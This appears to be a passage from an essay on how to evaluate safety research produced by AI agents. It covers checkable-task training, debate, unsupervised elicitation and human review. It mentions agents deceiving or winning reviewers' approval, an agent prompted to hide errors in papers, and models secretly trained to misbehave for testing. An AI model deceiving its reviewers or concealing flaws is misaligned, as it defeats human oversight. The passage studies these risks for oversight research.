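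This explains why being able to recognise good human research may not be enough to recognise good AI research. Reviewers usually know that their colleagues are trying to do good work and not just to win approval. With AI, they would need other evidence about how the work was produced, such as experiments on how a model's behaviour changes across kinds of task, or tools that reveal what is happening inside it.

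Carlsmith also separates empirical research, which experiments can correct, from conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it. He is cautiously optimistic that empirical work will be enough to build an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers. Huge amounts of automated empirical work could then improve the methods for evaluating conceptual research. But he accepts that even the safety case for that AI would be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine the evidence into an estimate of risk.

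Evidence about the process helps more against deliberate deception, which Bowkis and colleagues set aside, than against honest mistakes. The physicists who believed in the aether were wrong but were not hiding anything, and an agent without a hidden aim can still learn its reviewers' errors. To show that a process is accurate, a developer needs a record of how the process performed on similar questions with known answers.

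### Training on tasks that can be checked

One remedy is to train agents on related tasks that people can check and rely on the skill carrying over. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will become good at designing new ones. If the existing tests do not measure honesty, the agent may only become good at predicting the results of bad tests. Nobody could tell from its designs, because people have no reliable way to judge new honesty tests.

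Carlsmith suggests studying this in steps. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be evidence about level 3, though weaker evidence if level 3 involved a new kind of difficulty. Moving from running an honesty test to judging whether the test is relevant might involve such a change.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a simple version of the idea. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to separate malicious computer commands from safe ones. The probe ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only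 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model.

On another task, the same kind of probe classified political statements as true or false, but its outputs matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. The researchers could see this only because they had the correct answers.

A developer could test the remedy on safety research using papers that appeared after a model's training data ended and whose conclusions later work has confirmed or overturned. The developer would train a copy of the model on checkable tasks, then ask both the copy and the original which conclusions would hold. If the remedy works, the copy should do better than the original, even on papers that experts misjudged at the time. If it does better only where the experts were right, it may have learned to predict their opinions.

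### Decomposition and debate

Another approach is to make the hard judgment easier. Decomposition splits a question into smaller ones that people can answer. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides, and ideally a person has to judge only the point that would settle the disagreement. Both methods work best when someone can state the reasons for an answer. If an expert finds a safety case unconvincing as a whole but cannot say why, the other side has no specific objection to answer.

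Whether this is fatal depends on the kind of tacit knowledge. If nobody has asked the expert the right question, a skilled AI debater might draw out the missing reason, as the interviews about difficult cases did. If her judgment depends on how the parts fit together, splitting the case into parts may remove the clue she was using. This may have happened to the students who rated every course on every attribute, although they were not experts. The studies of formulas give decomposition some support, but researchers needed outcomes to show that adding up separate judgments worked better than an overall impression.

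Debate could also favour whichever answer is easier to defend. A safety researcher may rightly distrust a result because it resembles several earlier ones that failed, while the opposing debater has a neat argument for it. Letting debaters cite similar past cases, and asking the judge which are closest, might preserve more of the researcher's knowledge than asking only for reasons.

Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average online workers could evaluate new string theory, even if the task were split up and AI systems debated it. Bowkis and colleagues add that some of the smaller questions produced by splitting up a task will still be fuzzy. Existing methods also can't reliably combine uncertain answers that depend on one another, as in the example of the ten papers. Splitting up a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question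 how often that is true of safety research.

Researchers could test whether debate conveys tacit judgment by using completed studies with known flaws. Experts would judge each study as a whole and write down their reasons. A second group of experts would then look for the flaw using only those reasons. The important studies are those where the first group detected the flaw but the second could not. If judges with less expertise do better on these studies with a debate than without one, debate conveys something the written reasons left out.

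### Eliciting a model's own judgment

A pretrained language model may already contain a useful idea of good research. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, try to bring out such ideas without human labels. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels *D* with a high score on

*U*(*D*) = α*P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*)

*P* measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, *I* counts contradictions, such as "A is better than B" alongside "B is better than A", and α sets the balance between them. The search works as follows:

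1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the existing ones.
3. Resolve any contradictions by choosing the consistent labels with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If it falls, sometimes keep the change anyway, but less often as the search continues.

This worked well on several tasks. Models trained on ICM's labels judged 77.0% of mathematics solutions correctly, compared with 78.1% for models trained on correct labels. ICM identified which of two blog posts a man had written with about 80% accuracy. People were right only 60% of the time, even though their answers were perfectly consistent.

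ICM also did better than human labels at predicting which chatbot answers were more helpful and harmless (68.0% accuracy against 65.5%). The correct answer was the majority view of four people, so the result shows that ICM predicted common opinion well, but not that it could correct a mistake most people share.

ICM did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues tested it on an invented preference for poems that mentioned the sun, because the model's concept of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. A developer who checked a few labels would soon notice that failure. A failure would be harder to notice if the model had a clear but mistaken concept of good safety research, because the labels would be consistent and look sensible.

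*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this limit. It treats ICM and debate as ways of finding answers that fit together well according to the pretrained model, so their guarantees depend on how accurately that model reflects the world. If most of the model's training text contains the same mistake, the mistaken answers may fit together better than the correct ones.

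Canavan and colleagues used prompts in which a character agreed with one of two mathematics solutions, chosen at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods they tested by more than ten percentage points. The methods' confidence was also about as high for political value judgments as for mathematics. They did not test ICM itself, but they tested a method that needs less compute and produces similarly accurate labels. Combining several unsupervised predictors, or adding training on easy tasks, helped only in some cases.

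A harder test would use a field in which experts have changed their minds. Researchers could train a model only on text from before the change, then use ICM to label the claims that experts later reversed. If the labels matched the old consensus, ICM would be reproducing the common opinion of that time. For AI safety, researchers could avoid training a new model by using an existing one and testing it on claims about training methods that experiments overturned after its training data ended.

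Wen and colleagues still want people to check that a model interprets its instructions as intended. Checking one general standard may be easier than judging thousands of answers, but it is also a fuzzy task.

### Leaving the decision to people

Developers could use agents for the research but have human reviewers decide whether a system is safe enough to release. Those decisions would still be subject to the reviewers' errors, including errors they share. The reviewers also lack the quick, clear feedback that makes expert intuition trustworthy. They may never learn whether a system they rejected was safe, and may learn too late that one they approved was not.

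Human decisions have an advantage over a reward model if developers never train on the final verdicts, because no policy then learns directly how to win them. This protection is partial, since the agents may have trained on the approval of other people with the same blind spots. People can also respond to doubt by delaying a release, but only if their employer will accept the delay.

The amount of AI research could overwhelm the reviewers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having agents condense it into a few new studies that people can examine closely. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from these studies, and its accuracy would show how much information the studies had kept. But a condensed version of mistaken research could still score well. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest choosing and training reviewers carefully and organising their discussions better, but doubt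 that this will be enough.

They propose testing review methods by having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a set of papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. To test the release decision itself, experimenters could take a set of small models and secretly train some of them to misbehave in certain situations. Agents would write a safety assessment of each model, and reviewers would decide whether to approve it. The agents should already have been trained on reviewers' approval, so that the test includes errors that such training produces.

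The main result would be how often reviewers approve an unsafe model under each review method. Even if they approved none of 60 unsafe models, their true rate of mistaken approval could be as high as about 5%, and it could be higher for systems more capable than those tested.
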